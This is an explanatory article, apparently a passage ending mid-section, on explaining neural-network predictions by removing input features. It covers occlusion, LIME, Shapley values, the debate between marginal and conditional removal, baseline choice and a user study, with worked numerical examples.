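# Removing inputs from a neural network: how it is done and whether the result is a valid counterfactual

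## What it means to run a network with some inputs missing

Feature removal is a way of explaining the output of a machine-learning model, most often a neural network. A researcher runs the model on an input, runs it again with part of that input missing, and compares the two outputs. If an image classifier labels a photograph "Pomeranian", and the probability of that label drops sharply when a grey square covers the dog's face, the label seems to have depended on the face. More than two dozen published methods use this comparison on photographs, text and tables of records. But a standard network cannot take a partial input, so something must replace the missing part, and the replacement itself can change the output.

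A classifier's accuracy on examples held back from training doesn't show what its predictions depend on. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the held-out posts, but its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A classifier that relies on such words is unlikely to work well on text from other sources.

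Removing part of an input is meant to answer a counterfactual question: what would the output have been if that part had not been there? *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference and to subtractive counterfactuals in psychology, in which a person mentally deletes an event to judge whether it caused an outcome. Here, the outcome being explained is the model's output. If a model's prediction of flu weakens when "sneeze" is missing from the patient's record, a doctor learns something about the model but nothing about what causes flu.

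### Every slot needs a number

Much of the vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. Each player is either in a group or out of it. For example, a firm with ten employees can open with any seven of them, and the day's profit is the value of that group. Game theorists call any such group a *coalition*, and the *value function* v assigns each coalition S a value v(S).

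In a neural network, the players are *features*. A feature is one removable piece of the input, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word, a passage or a table column. The coalition S is the set of features that remain, and v(S) is the network's output when only those features are present.

A network is a fixed function f of n numbers, and its multiplications and additions need a number in each of the n input slots. If one slot is blank, f is undefined, so there is no output, not even a low or uncertain one. A zero is not a blank, because it is a value with its own meaning. In a column of Celsius temperatures zero means freezing, and in a common way of storing images it means black.

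So v needs a *removal rule*, a procedure that decides what the network receives in place of absent features. The simplest rule replaces each absent feature with a *baseline value* fixed in advance, such as zero or the feature's average. Covert and colleagues set two conditions for a proper rule. With every feature present, it must return the original output f(x). And the result for a coalition S must not vary with the values of features outside S, since otherwise some of the missing information still reaches the network. Blurring part of an image fails the second condition, because a large object such as a mountain remains visible. These conditions are weak because they determine v only for the full coalition, and every other value still depends on the choice of rule.

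### Scoring the features

With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so v usually has too many values to report. Most methods therefore summarize v as an *attribution*, which gives each feature one score for its contribution to the output. The most direct score is *leave-one-out*, the change in output when only that feature is missing. For feature i, it is v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the set of all features. Computing it takes one run of the network per feature, plus the original run.

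The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a game, takes every coalition into account. Start with no features and add them one at a time in some order. When feature i enters, record how much v changes. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Of the n! possible orders, |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! meet this condition, because the features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S.

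The formula is appealing because the Shapley value is the only way of scoring features that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to v(N) minus the value of the empty coalition. Two features that make the same difference to every coalition must get equal scores, and a feature that never makes any difference must get zero. If v is the sum of two other value functions, its scores must be the sums of theirs. These conditions constrain how v is divided but not v itself, so the scores meet all four even when a poor removal rule makes v the wrong quantity to divide.

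The other drawback is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the value of v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which is over a million for twenty features, so practical methods estimate the result by sampling.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, scores features by regression. It switches off random subsets of features, by dropping words or greying out patches of similar pixels, and runs the model on each altered input. It then fits a weighted sum of the features' on/off states to the model's outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. The sum includes only a few features, and their coefficients are the attributions.

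### A unit with two inputs

We can see how much these choices matter in a single unit of a kind common in neural networks. Suppose the unit computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which means it adds its inputs, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. We want to explain its output of 1 on the input (1, 1). The table gives v for each coalition under two removal rules, one that sets absent inputs to 0 and one that sets them to 1.

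| Inputs kept | Unit receives (baseline 0) | v (baseline 0) | Unit receives (baseline 1) | v (baseline 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| x1 only | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| x2 only | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

With a baseline of 0, removing either input drops the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each input a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, twice the output they are meant to explain. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. The first input to enter adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each averages 0.5 and the scores sum to 1. Both results are correct. Leave-one-out shows that each input was necessary, while the Shapley value splits the credit for their joint effect.

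Leave-one-out does worse when inputs duplicate each other. If the unit instead computes min(1, x1 + x2), either input alone is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing one input changes nothing, so both inputs score 0, even though removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Each input's Shapley value is again 0.5. Covert and colleagues note that this weakness also appears in practice, where removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a good deal as a group.

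If we set the baseline for the first unit to 1, every coalition has the value 1, so every difference is 0 and both inputs score 0 under both leave-one-out and the Shapley value. The unit and its input are the same as before, but the explanation has gone from equal credit to none because the meaning of "absent" has changed. Both methods are working correctly. The baseline happens to equal the actual input, so replacing an input with its baseline changes nothing.

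### From grey squares to SHAP

In image recognition, the practice goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs was locating the object in a picture or only using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class and the top label at each position, a procedure now called occlusion. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but left a nearby ball in view. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects, though they showed only three photographs, chosen as illustrations.

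Researchers began using Shapley values to explain individual predictions a little earlier. According to Covert and colleagues, Štrumbelj and co-workers proposed in 2009 to train a separate model for every subset of features, so that absent features needed no replacement values. Each model truly lacks the missing features, but the method is impractical for more than a handful of features, and it explains a family of models rather than the single model in question. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko returned to a single model, filling in absent features with values drawn uniformly from each feature's range and estimating the Shapley values by sampling.

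LIME followed in 2016, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then combined the two lines of work. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all express an output as a constant plus one score per feature, and that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions similar to Shapley's. LIME's weights, chosen by rule of thumb, do not in general produce these values. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that do, which are largest for coalitions containing almost none or almost all of the features, and called the method Kernel SHAP. They noted that "most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values", so they defined v(S) as the model's average output given the kept features. Kernel SHAP approximates this average by replacing the missing features with values from the data, as if the features were independent. Researchers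 have disagreed ever since about whether replacement values should be drawn to fit the kept features (*conditional* removal) or drawn regardless of them (*marginal* removal).

### Three choices behind 26 methods

By 2020 the literature held a crowd of methods with separate names and justifications. Covert and colleagues went through it and found 26 that work by removing features, and that differ in only three choices:

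- how the method removes features, for instance with zeros, with values drawn from data, or by training a new model without them;
- which output it studies, such as the probability of one class for one input, or the model's error over a whole dataset;
- how it summarizes the effects, by leave-one-out, Shapley values, a fitted sum, or a short list of the most influential features.

Two of the six methods that show the pattern are older statistical tools that score a feature across a whole dataset. The permutation test shuffles the feature's column and measures how much the error grows, while feature ablation retrains the model without that column.

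| Method | In place of absent features | Output studied | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | a fixed value | one prediction | leave-one-out |
| LIME, for images | a fixed value | one prediction | fitted sum |
| Štrumbelj's 2009 method | nothing; a separate model per coalition | one prediction | Shapley value |
| Kernel SHAP | values drawn from the data | one prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | values drawn from the data | error over a dataset | leave-one-out |
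| Feature ablation | nothing; a separate model per feature | error over a dataset | leave-one-out |

The three choices are independent, so any entry in one column can be combined with any entry in the others. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by mixing them. The label "SHAP" or "occlusion" therefore doesn't fully specify how a study removed its inputs, since the same summary can be used with quite different removal rules.

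Of the three, the removal rule deserves the most suspicion. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution, and hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those methods differed in many ways, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the removal rule. In the two-input unit, changing only the baseline was enough to wipe out the explanation.

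### Out-of-distribution inputs

The unit in the example had a formula that someone wrote down. A real network gets its formula from training, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers on the training examples. This constrains f at those examples and may also constrain it at similar inputs. For inputs unlike the training examples, f still returns a number, because the arithmetic works for any input, but training did little to determine that number. Such inputs are called *out-of-distribution*. An input can be out-of-distribution even when each of its values is ordinary, as in a table row that combines an age of 6 with forty years of employment, two values that never occur together.

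Suppose the training data for a two-input network contain only (0, 0), with the answer 0, and (1, 1), with the answer 1. Then max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), min(1, x1 + x2) and the average of x1 and x2 all fit the data perfectly. If we explain the output at (1, 1) using a baseline of 0, removing x2 changes the input to (1, 0), which never appeared in training. The three functions output 0, 1 and 0.5 there, so the leave-one-out score of x2 is 1, 0 or 0.5. Each score is correct for its own function, but neither the training data nor test inputs from the same distribution give a reason to prefer one function over another.

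The Shapley value is 0.5 for each input in all three cases because all three functions treat their inputs alike. But networks that fit the same data can have different Shapley values. A network that returns x1 and ignores x2 also fits this data, and its Shapley values are 1 and 0. With many features, Shapley values in one respect depend more than leave-one-out on how the network handles inputs unlike its training data. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so for a photograph cut into 100 patches, half of the weight falls on comparisons in which at least 50 patches are missing, and few training photographs resemble such inputs.

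The output can therefore drop after removal either because the network has lost information that its prediction depended on, or because it has received an input on which its behaviour is close to arbitrary. We can't tell which from the size of the drop. The Pomeranian example is fairly easy to interpret because the label changed to a ball that was in the picture. If it had changed to an object that wasn't there, we would first suspect that the grey square had caused the change.

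## Deciding which "what if" question the removal should answer

"The output without this feature" can mean several things, and the meanings come apart when features are correlated. Take a person's age and whether that person holds a driving licence, a pair that Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, uses to illustrate the problem. Suppose an insurer's network predicts the cost of claims from these two features, and we want to know what age contributed to its output for a 40-year-old with a licence. We could remove the age in three ways:

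- Force other people's ages into the age slot and leave the licence at "yes". This shows how the output responds to the slot, but some of the inputs now describe an eight-year-old with a licence.
- Imagine that nobody recorded the age. The licence still tells us that the person is at least 16, so we average the network's output over the ages of licence holders. This gives the output to expect from partial knowledge.
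- Train a new network on data with no age column and run it on the licence alone. This shows what prediction is possible when ages were never available.

### The formulas

Let x_S stand for the values of the kept features in the input we are explaining, and X_A for random values of the absent features. E means "the average of". Forcing values into the slots corresponds to *marginal removal*:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) ]

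Here X_A comes from the data as a whole. In practice a researcher picks examples at random, copies their values into the absent slots, and averages the outputs. Treating the features as unobserved corresponds to *conditional removal*:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) | X_S = x_S ]

The vertical bar means "given that", so X_A now comes only from examples whose kept features match those of the input. The two formulas agree if the features are independent. Otherwise, as Sarpong and Commey point out, they lead to different Shapley values. Conditional removal is also much harder to compute. Few examples match an input exactly on several features, so conditional removal usually needs an extra model of how the features depend on each other.

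Papers name these kinds of removal differently. Many call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational". But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random, conditional and interventional replacement as three separate rules, and its interventional rule follows the causal structure of the data. Under that rule, if age is kept and licence status is removed, age would influence the replacement licence status, because age affects who gets a licence. If licence status is kept and age is removed, licence status would not influence the replacement age.

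Marginal removal also has two versions, because the absent features can take their values together from one example or separately from several. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this choice can change the scores, using the function x1·x2 and data that contain (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. The function's average output is 0.5 if both values come from the same example and 0.25 if they come from separate draws. Because the output at (1, 1) is 1, the scores there add up to 0.5 in the first version and 0.75 in the second.

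### Two networks with the same outputs on all the data

Suppose the data contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often. One network computes f = x1 and another computes g = 2·x1 − x2. Both return 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, so no test on this data distinguishes them. The table gives v for each coalition when we explain the output at (1, 1).

| Inputs kept | f, marginal | g, marginal | f and g, conditional |
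|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x1 and x2** | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Marginal removal gets the value 2 for g by holding x1 at 1 and drawing x2 from the data. Half the time x2 is 1 and g returns 1. The other half x2 is −1 and g returns 3, which it never returns on real data. With only x2 kept, the outputs are 1 and −3, which average −1. So adding x1 raises the value by 2 and adding x2 lowers it by 1, regardless of which is added first.

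Conditional removal only uses combinations of inputs that occur in the data. Once we know that x1 is 1, x2 must be 1 as well, so keeping either input has the same effect as keeping both. Whichever input enters first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of 0.5.

Both results are awkward. The marginal scores differ between f and g only because of the outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), inputs that never occur. The conditional scores give x2 half the credit for f's output, although changing x2 never changes that output. More generally, conditional removal uses a network's outputs only at inputs that the data can produce, so any two networks that agree on those inputs get the same conditional scores.

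Retraining also gives (0.5, 0.5) here. A new network trained on x1 alone learns to return 1 when x1 is 1, and one trained on x2 alone learns to return 1 when x2 is 1. With no inputs, the best constant guess under squared error is 0. Retraining matches conditional removal here because of a general relationship. If a network returns the average correct answer for every input, averaging its outputs over the unobserved features gives the average correct answer for the kept ones, which is also what an ideal network trained on the kept features alone would return.

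Real networks fall short of that ideal, so conditional removal and retraining give different results. Suppose training stopped early and the network returns 0.6 at (1, 1) instead of 1. Conditional removal of x2 leaves the output at 0.6, while a fully trained network without x2 returns 1. Retraining therefore measures what information the data contain, even if the existing network doesn't use it.

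### The causal argument for marginal removal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that marginal removal is the correct definition, not just an approximation that is easier to compute. The argument starts from the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose X1, X2 and X3 have a common cause, and all three affect Y. If we observe a high X1, we should expect high values of X2 and X3 too, so part of the change in Y is due to them. If we set X1 by hand, written do(X1 = x1) in Judea Pearl's notation, X2 and X3 keep their usual distribution and the change in Y comes from X1 alone.

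They then distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers in the network's input slots. The two normally coincide, but a programmer can overwrite the age slot without making anyone older. The slots are the only direct causes of the output, so we don't need to know how the features cause one another in the world. If we set the slots in S and leave the others alone, the others keep their natural joint distribution. With Y as the network's output, this gives

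E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_A) ]

and the right-hand side is marginal removal. This turns the usual view of Kernel SHAP on its head. Lundberg and Lee had defined v(S) by the conditional formula and used the marginal one to approximate it. According to Janzing and colleagues, the approximation was the right quantity from the start, and attempts to "improve" it make it worse.

The equation correctly describes what happens when someone overwrites the slots, but the experiments add less support. Janzing and colleagues computed both kinds of Shapley value for linear functions, using simulated data with three and ten features and smartphone movement data, and found smaller errors for the marginal kind. They defined the correct score as each feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear function, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments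 show how far conditional scores are from marginal ones but cannot show which are correct.

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position by considering what conditions a good score should meet. One condition is that a feature the model never uses should score zero. They test conditional removal on a model that computes y² and ignores its other input, x. Nearly all of their data points (x, y) are split equally between (1, 1) and (1, 2), and a tiny fraction are (5, 5). At (5, 5) the output is 25, which is about 22.5 above the average. Knowing either x or y is enough to identify the input as (5, 5), so each gets half of that difference, about 11.25, even though the model ignores x.

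The same thing happens on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could conclude from such scores that a model relies on a feature its designers deliberately left out.

These scores still satisfy Shapley's condition on features that make no difference, because the condition applies to v rather than f. In the two-network example, keeping x2 raises the conditional v from 0 to 1 even though x2 has no effect on f.

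Their other complaint is that sparse data can give every feature the same score. If every value in a patient's record is unique in the dataset, matching on any one feature leaves only that patient. The first feature to enter gets the whole difference and the rest get nothing, so averaging over all orders makes the scores equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten scores identical. This problem comes from estimating by exact matches. Averaging over similar patients reduces it, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide how similar the patients should be.

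Their alternative is *Baseline Shapley*, which replaces absent features with those of one chosen reference input b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_A)

They prove that, under some technical conditions, it is the only method that meets five requirements. Three are Shapley's conditions on unused features, equal features and sums, applied to f itself instead of v. The fourth is that changing a feature's units or zero point changes no score. The fifth is that if the function never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score. These requirements don't determine b, which has a large effect on the scores. With b = (−1, −1), the scores at (1, 1) are (2, 0) for f and (4, −2) for g. With b = (1, 1), they are all zero.

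Sundararajan and Najmi see some value in this freedom. A bank explaining why it rejected a loan can choose a reference input with the applicant's age, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. If no single reference is convincing, they suggest averaging the scores over references drawn from the data, which is marginal removal. Averaging the scores for the two baselines above gives (1, 0) for f and (2, −1) for g, as in the table.

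Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed". For two features, he shows that the conditional Shapley values are the average of two sets of causal scores, one computed as if x1 caused x2 and the other as if x2 caused x1. He argues that conditional removal therefore treats correlation as causation in both directions. His formula for linear models also shows that a feature the model doesn't use can get credit. If f = x1 and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, then x2 gets a score of ρ·x2/2. At x1 = x2 = 1, that score is 0.2 when ρ = 0.4 and 0.5 when ρ = 1.

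Rozenfeld's charge is fair if a reader takes the scores for causal effects. But someone who wants to know what output to expect from an incomplete record isn't making a causal claim. A licence is evidence about a person's age even though it doesn't cause the age. Rozenfeld also treats marginal removal's unrealistic inputs as a practical problem that comes from sparse data or poor extrapolation and can often be at least partly fixed. This seems too optimistic for cases like f and g. The data never contain (1, −1), so a larger sample from the same source would not determine the right output there.

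### The case for conditional removal, and its price

Defenders of conditional removal base their case on those unrealistic inputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features and reported that it came closer to the true Shapley values. But they took the conditional values as the true ones, so they assumed their definition in this comparison, just as Janzing and colleagues assumed theirs in their experiments. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) also defend conditional removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, where the "data manifold" is the set of inputs that the data can plausibly produce.

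The best argument for conditional removal may be that it evaluates the network only on inputs that can occur. If x1 and x2 are always equal wherever someone uses the network, f and g will never give different outputs, and a difference between their explanations has no practical meaning. But this argument depends on the correlation continuing to hold. If a sensor fails, or someone uses the network on a population in which the two features differ, f and g will behave quite differently, and the conditional scores won't show this in advance.

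Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Conditional removal needs a separate distribution for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, and estimating that many requires adding assumptions that the original model doesn't contain. The scores also depend on which columns count as features. Suppose we add to our example a third column x3 that always equals x1, and leave f = x1 unchanged. Any one of the three columns now determines the other two, so all three get equal scores, and the score of x1 falls from 0.5 to 0.33. With ten identical columns, it would be 0.1.

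Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness auditors can get different numbers for the same function when a sensitive feature has a perfect stand-in among the other columns. This happens if one auditor counts the stand-in as a separate feature and the other does not.

In an earlier paper, Frye and co-workers proposed one remedy, which uses causal knowledge to average only over the orders in which causes enter before their effects. If we know that x1 determines x2, then x1 enters first and the conditional scores become (1, 0) for both f and g. If x2 determines x1, they become (0, 1), and an input that f doesn't use gets all the credit for f's output. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior causal knowledge a serious limitation.

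Kumar and colleagues are just as critical of marginal removal. Suppose a model uses features X1, X2 and an engineered feature X3 = X1·X2. If marginal removal keeps the first two and draws X3 at random, almost every resulting input violates that equation. The model's outputs on these out-of-distribution inputs then enter every score. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-workers, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanation looks fair.

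Both objections are valid, but they matter more in some cases than in others. Marginal removal does little harm if the features are nearly independent, or if tests show that the network behaves sensibly on the altered inputs. The number of columns matters less for conditional removal if nobody would split or duplicate the features.

### Matching the question to the purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of removal rule should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend marginal removal for explaining a particular model and conditional removal for learning about the process that generated the data, with one example of each.

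In the first case, a bank has refused a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features in each order with their averages over all applicants. The predicted log odds of default fell much further under the marginal ranking. The conditional values had given credit to correlated features that had little or no influence on the model, so changing those features does not help the applicant.

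This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount by which the output changes when that feature moves to its mean. The marginal ranking therefore picks the most effective replacements. It correctly describes how the bank's model responds to its input slots, but it is less informative about real applicants, who can't change one feature and hold everything else fixed. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job may also have a shorter employment history.

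The second case concerns gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. To have a known right answer, Chen and colleagues simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal scores, however far down the list one looked. A biologist deciding which genes to test next would want every plausible member of a correlated group, including those the Lasso dropped.

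Chen and colleagues also applied marginal removal to an Elastic Net, which is more popular than the Lasso for this kind of work and spreads weight over correlated features during training. Credit then spread across correlated genes without any conditional scores. So part of the advantage of conditional removal came from correcting the Lasso's known tendency to concentrate weight on only some correlated features, and choosing another model can do much the same.

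The distinction is useful but doesn't settle some cases, such as audits for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without using body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional removal gave it some credit because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues suggest that nonzero scores like this could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers excluded, but Sundararajan and Najmi regard them as false alarms.

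The choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on what the auditor means by "use". Marginal scores are suitable if the law forbids feeding a model someone's ethnicity. The law may instead forbid decisions that track ethnicity through a postcode, and conditional scores come closer to addressing that concern. But a conditional score doesn't show how the model works. In our example, a network that returns x1 and another that returns x2 both get (0.5, 0.5), so if x1 is sensitive, its score is the same whether the network uses only x1 or ignores it. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary analysis of correlations can also find stand-ins for a sensitive input.

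### What readers expect an explanation to report

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the case against unrealistic inputs needs a better argument than the claim that a fall in output is ambiguous, which they trace to Hooker and co-workers. They reply that there is no ambiguity for a single trained network, because replacing the features changed its output. The output might have changed differently if the network had been trained on such inputs, but then it would be a different network.

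Their own argument concerns what people take an explanation to mean. They borrow the term *socially misaligned* from Jacovi and Goldberg for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. For example, readers may believe that a highlighted passage was the basis of a decision when another step picked the passage after the decision was made. The highlighting then misleads them, even if it is accurate on its own terms.

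The argument is that people expect a feature's score to reflect how the network has learned to treat that feature as evidence. The network learns this from its data, through its training algorithm. But the data did little to determine the output on an unrealistic input. The random starting weights and the designer's choices, such as the architecture and training settings, have more influence there, and readers don't expect an explanation to reflect those. Scores that depend on such outputs are therefore socially misaligned.

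Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the language model BERT. Suppose a developer further trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a special mask symbol. Every masked input is then just that symbol. The dictionary doesn't contain the symbol, so the sentiment data never determined the model's output for it. Yet each word's importance score is the difference between the output for the word and the output for the symbol. If two training runs both gave "superb" a 98% chance of being positive, but gave the symbol 50% in one run and 90% in the other, the importance of "superb" would be 48 points in the first run and 8 in the second.

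The networks f and g show the same effect exactly. Suppose a network computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the two weights to reduce the squared error. The inputs x1 and x2 are equal in every example, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference keeps its starting value. Training stops when the weights add up to 1, so a network that starts with weights (0.5, −0.5) ends as f, with weights (1, 0), and one that starts with (1.5, −1.5) ends as g, with weights (2, −1).

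The marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are these final weights. The data determine their sum, and the random start alone determines the gap between them. If the designer adds a small penalty on large weights, as is common, both networks end close to (0.5, 0.5), and the gap then reflects the designer's choice. The conditional scores are 0.5 each in all of these cases, except that the penalty shrinks them slightly.

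Hase and colleagues extend the argument to tests that evaluate explanations by removing features and measuring how much the output falls, since those tests use the same outputs. Their remedy is to include masked inputs in training, so that the data help determine the model's outputs on them.

The weakest step is the claim about what people expect. Hase and colleagues define "people" as typical readers who have heard that such explanations identify the features "important" to a decision, and acknowledge that different groups may read them differently. They cite no study that asked readers what they expect a score to include. A customer who wants to know what counted against an application may well expect only learned evidence. An engineer looking for faults may want to know about every response of the network, including accidental ones. If g outputs 3 on (1, −1), anyone who uses g where x1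 and x2 can differ faces a risk, even though the starting weights caused that output.

Hase and colleagues note that random starting weights, the order of the training data and the training settings affect outputs on ordinary inputs as well as unrealistic ones. The difference is one of degree, so the argument needs some idea of how much influence is too much. They expect their remedy to greatly reduce the problem but don't claim to eliminate it. The remedy also helps only if someone can train or retrain the network. By their reasoning, a retrained version of a network already in service is a different network, so explanations of it don't automatically apply to the original.

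These objections limit the argument but don't refute it. A reader who sees only a list of important words can't tell that half of a score may be due to the mask symbol. Stating which counterfactual the score describes would correct part of the misunderstanding, but it wouldn't make the score more stable across training runs.

### A test with human users

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of removal rule affects the decisions of people who read explanations. The study compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they replace absent features. These included marginal and conditional removal, baselines of zero and of the mean, and a "joint-marginal" version that draws every absent feature separately. Several of the researchers work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, and the study used the company's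 card-payment data alongside four public datasets on maternal health, credit and income.

The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. For each case they saw a model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and a short text based on those values. The layout was always the same. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

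Compared with no explanation, none of the eight versions reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but some raised confidence. Conditional explanations multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, and mean-baseline explanations by 1.49. The ratio for marginal removal, 1.11, was too small to distinguish from no effect. Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest, with odds of a "clear" rating 1.52 times the average, and the zero baseline most confusing, with odds 0.57 times the average. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations which raise confidence without raising accuracy may encourage people to rely too much on a model.

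They also checked whether standard numerical tests of explanations, including the effect of deleting highly ranked features, predicted these reactions. None was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the scores on fewer features, which many researchers assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

The study could have missed a modest benefit or harm to accuracy. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.76 for marginal removal to 1.19 for the joint-marginal version, with standard errors of about 0.14 to 0.23. The models were logistic regressions and boosted decision trees trained on tabular data, and people may react differently to explanations of neural networks for images or text.

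The comparison between rules is also less reliable because the team trained small networks to predict the Shapley values instead of computing them for each case, which would have been too slow. The predicted top feature matched the one from a slower, more accurate calculation 80% of the time for marginal removal and 63% of the time for conditional removal. The conditional explanations that raised confidence were therefore often poor approximations of the true conditional scores. Participants also rated whether an explanation was clear but were not asked what they thought it meant for a feature to be absent, so the study does not show whether readers expect what Hase and colleagues suppose.

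## Replacing missing inputs with a fixed baseline value

Replacing missing inputs with zero or the mean takes only one run of the network for each subset of inputs kept, while marginal and conditional removal average over many runs. But the network processes the fixed value like any other input value, and the effect of that value depends on the type of feature, how the data was preprocessed and what the network has learned.

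### Zero and the mean

Zero is a common default, but it suits some features better than others. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, point to a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 is itself a category. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, consider a model that has learned very low blood sugar is dangerous. If we "remove" a patient's blood sugar by setting it to 0, the model receives a fatal value, and its risk estimate may rise sharply.

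The meaning of zero also changes with preprocessing, so two papers that both report a "zero baseline" may be using different baselines. Engineers often standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, after which 0 represents the mean. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers use as a small model of chaos. With a zero baseline in the original units, the scores explain the departure from a state the system never visits, in which all three variables are zero. In standardized units, they explain the departure from the average state.

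For a single feature, the mean is usually less extreme than a raw zero. But the means of several features may form a combination that never occurs, as Higgs and colleagues also warn. The two-network example in the previous section had only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in its data, so its mean input, (0, 0), was absent from the data, just like (1, −1). The mean of a yes/no column, such as whether someone has a driving licence, can be 0.7, which is not a possible value for any person. Filling part of a photograph with the average colour creates a grey patch with edges that the original did not have.

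### Integrated Gradients and its blind spot

Baselines also matter in methods that never remove features one at a time. One of the best known is *Integrated Gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan and two co-workers introduced in 2017. It starts at a baseline input b, moves all the features together in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

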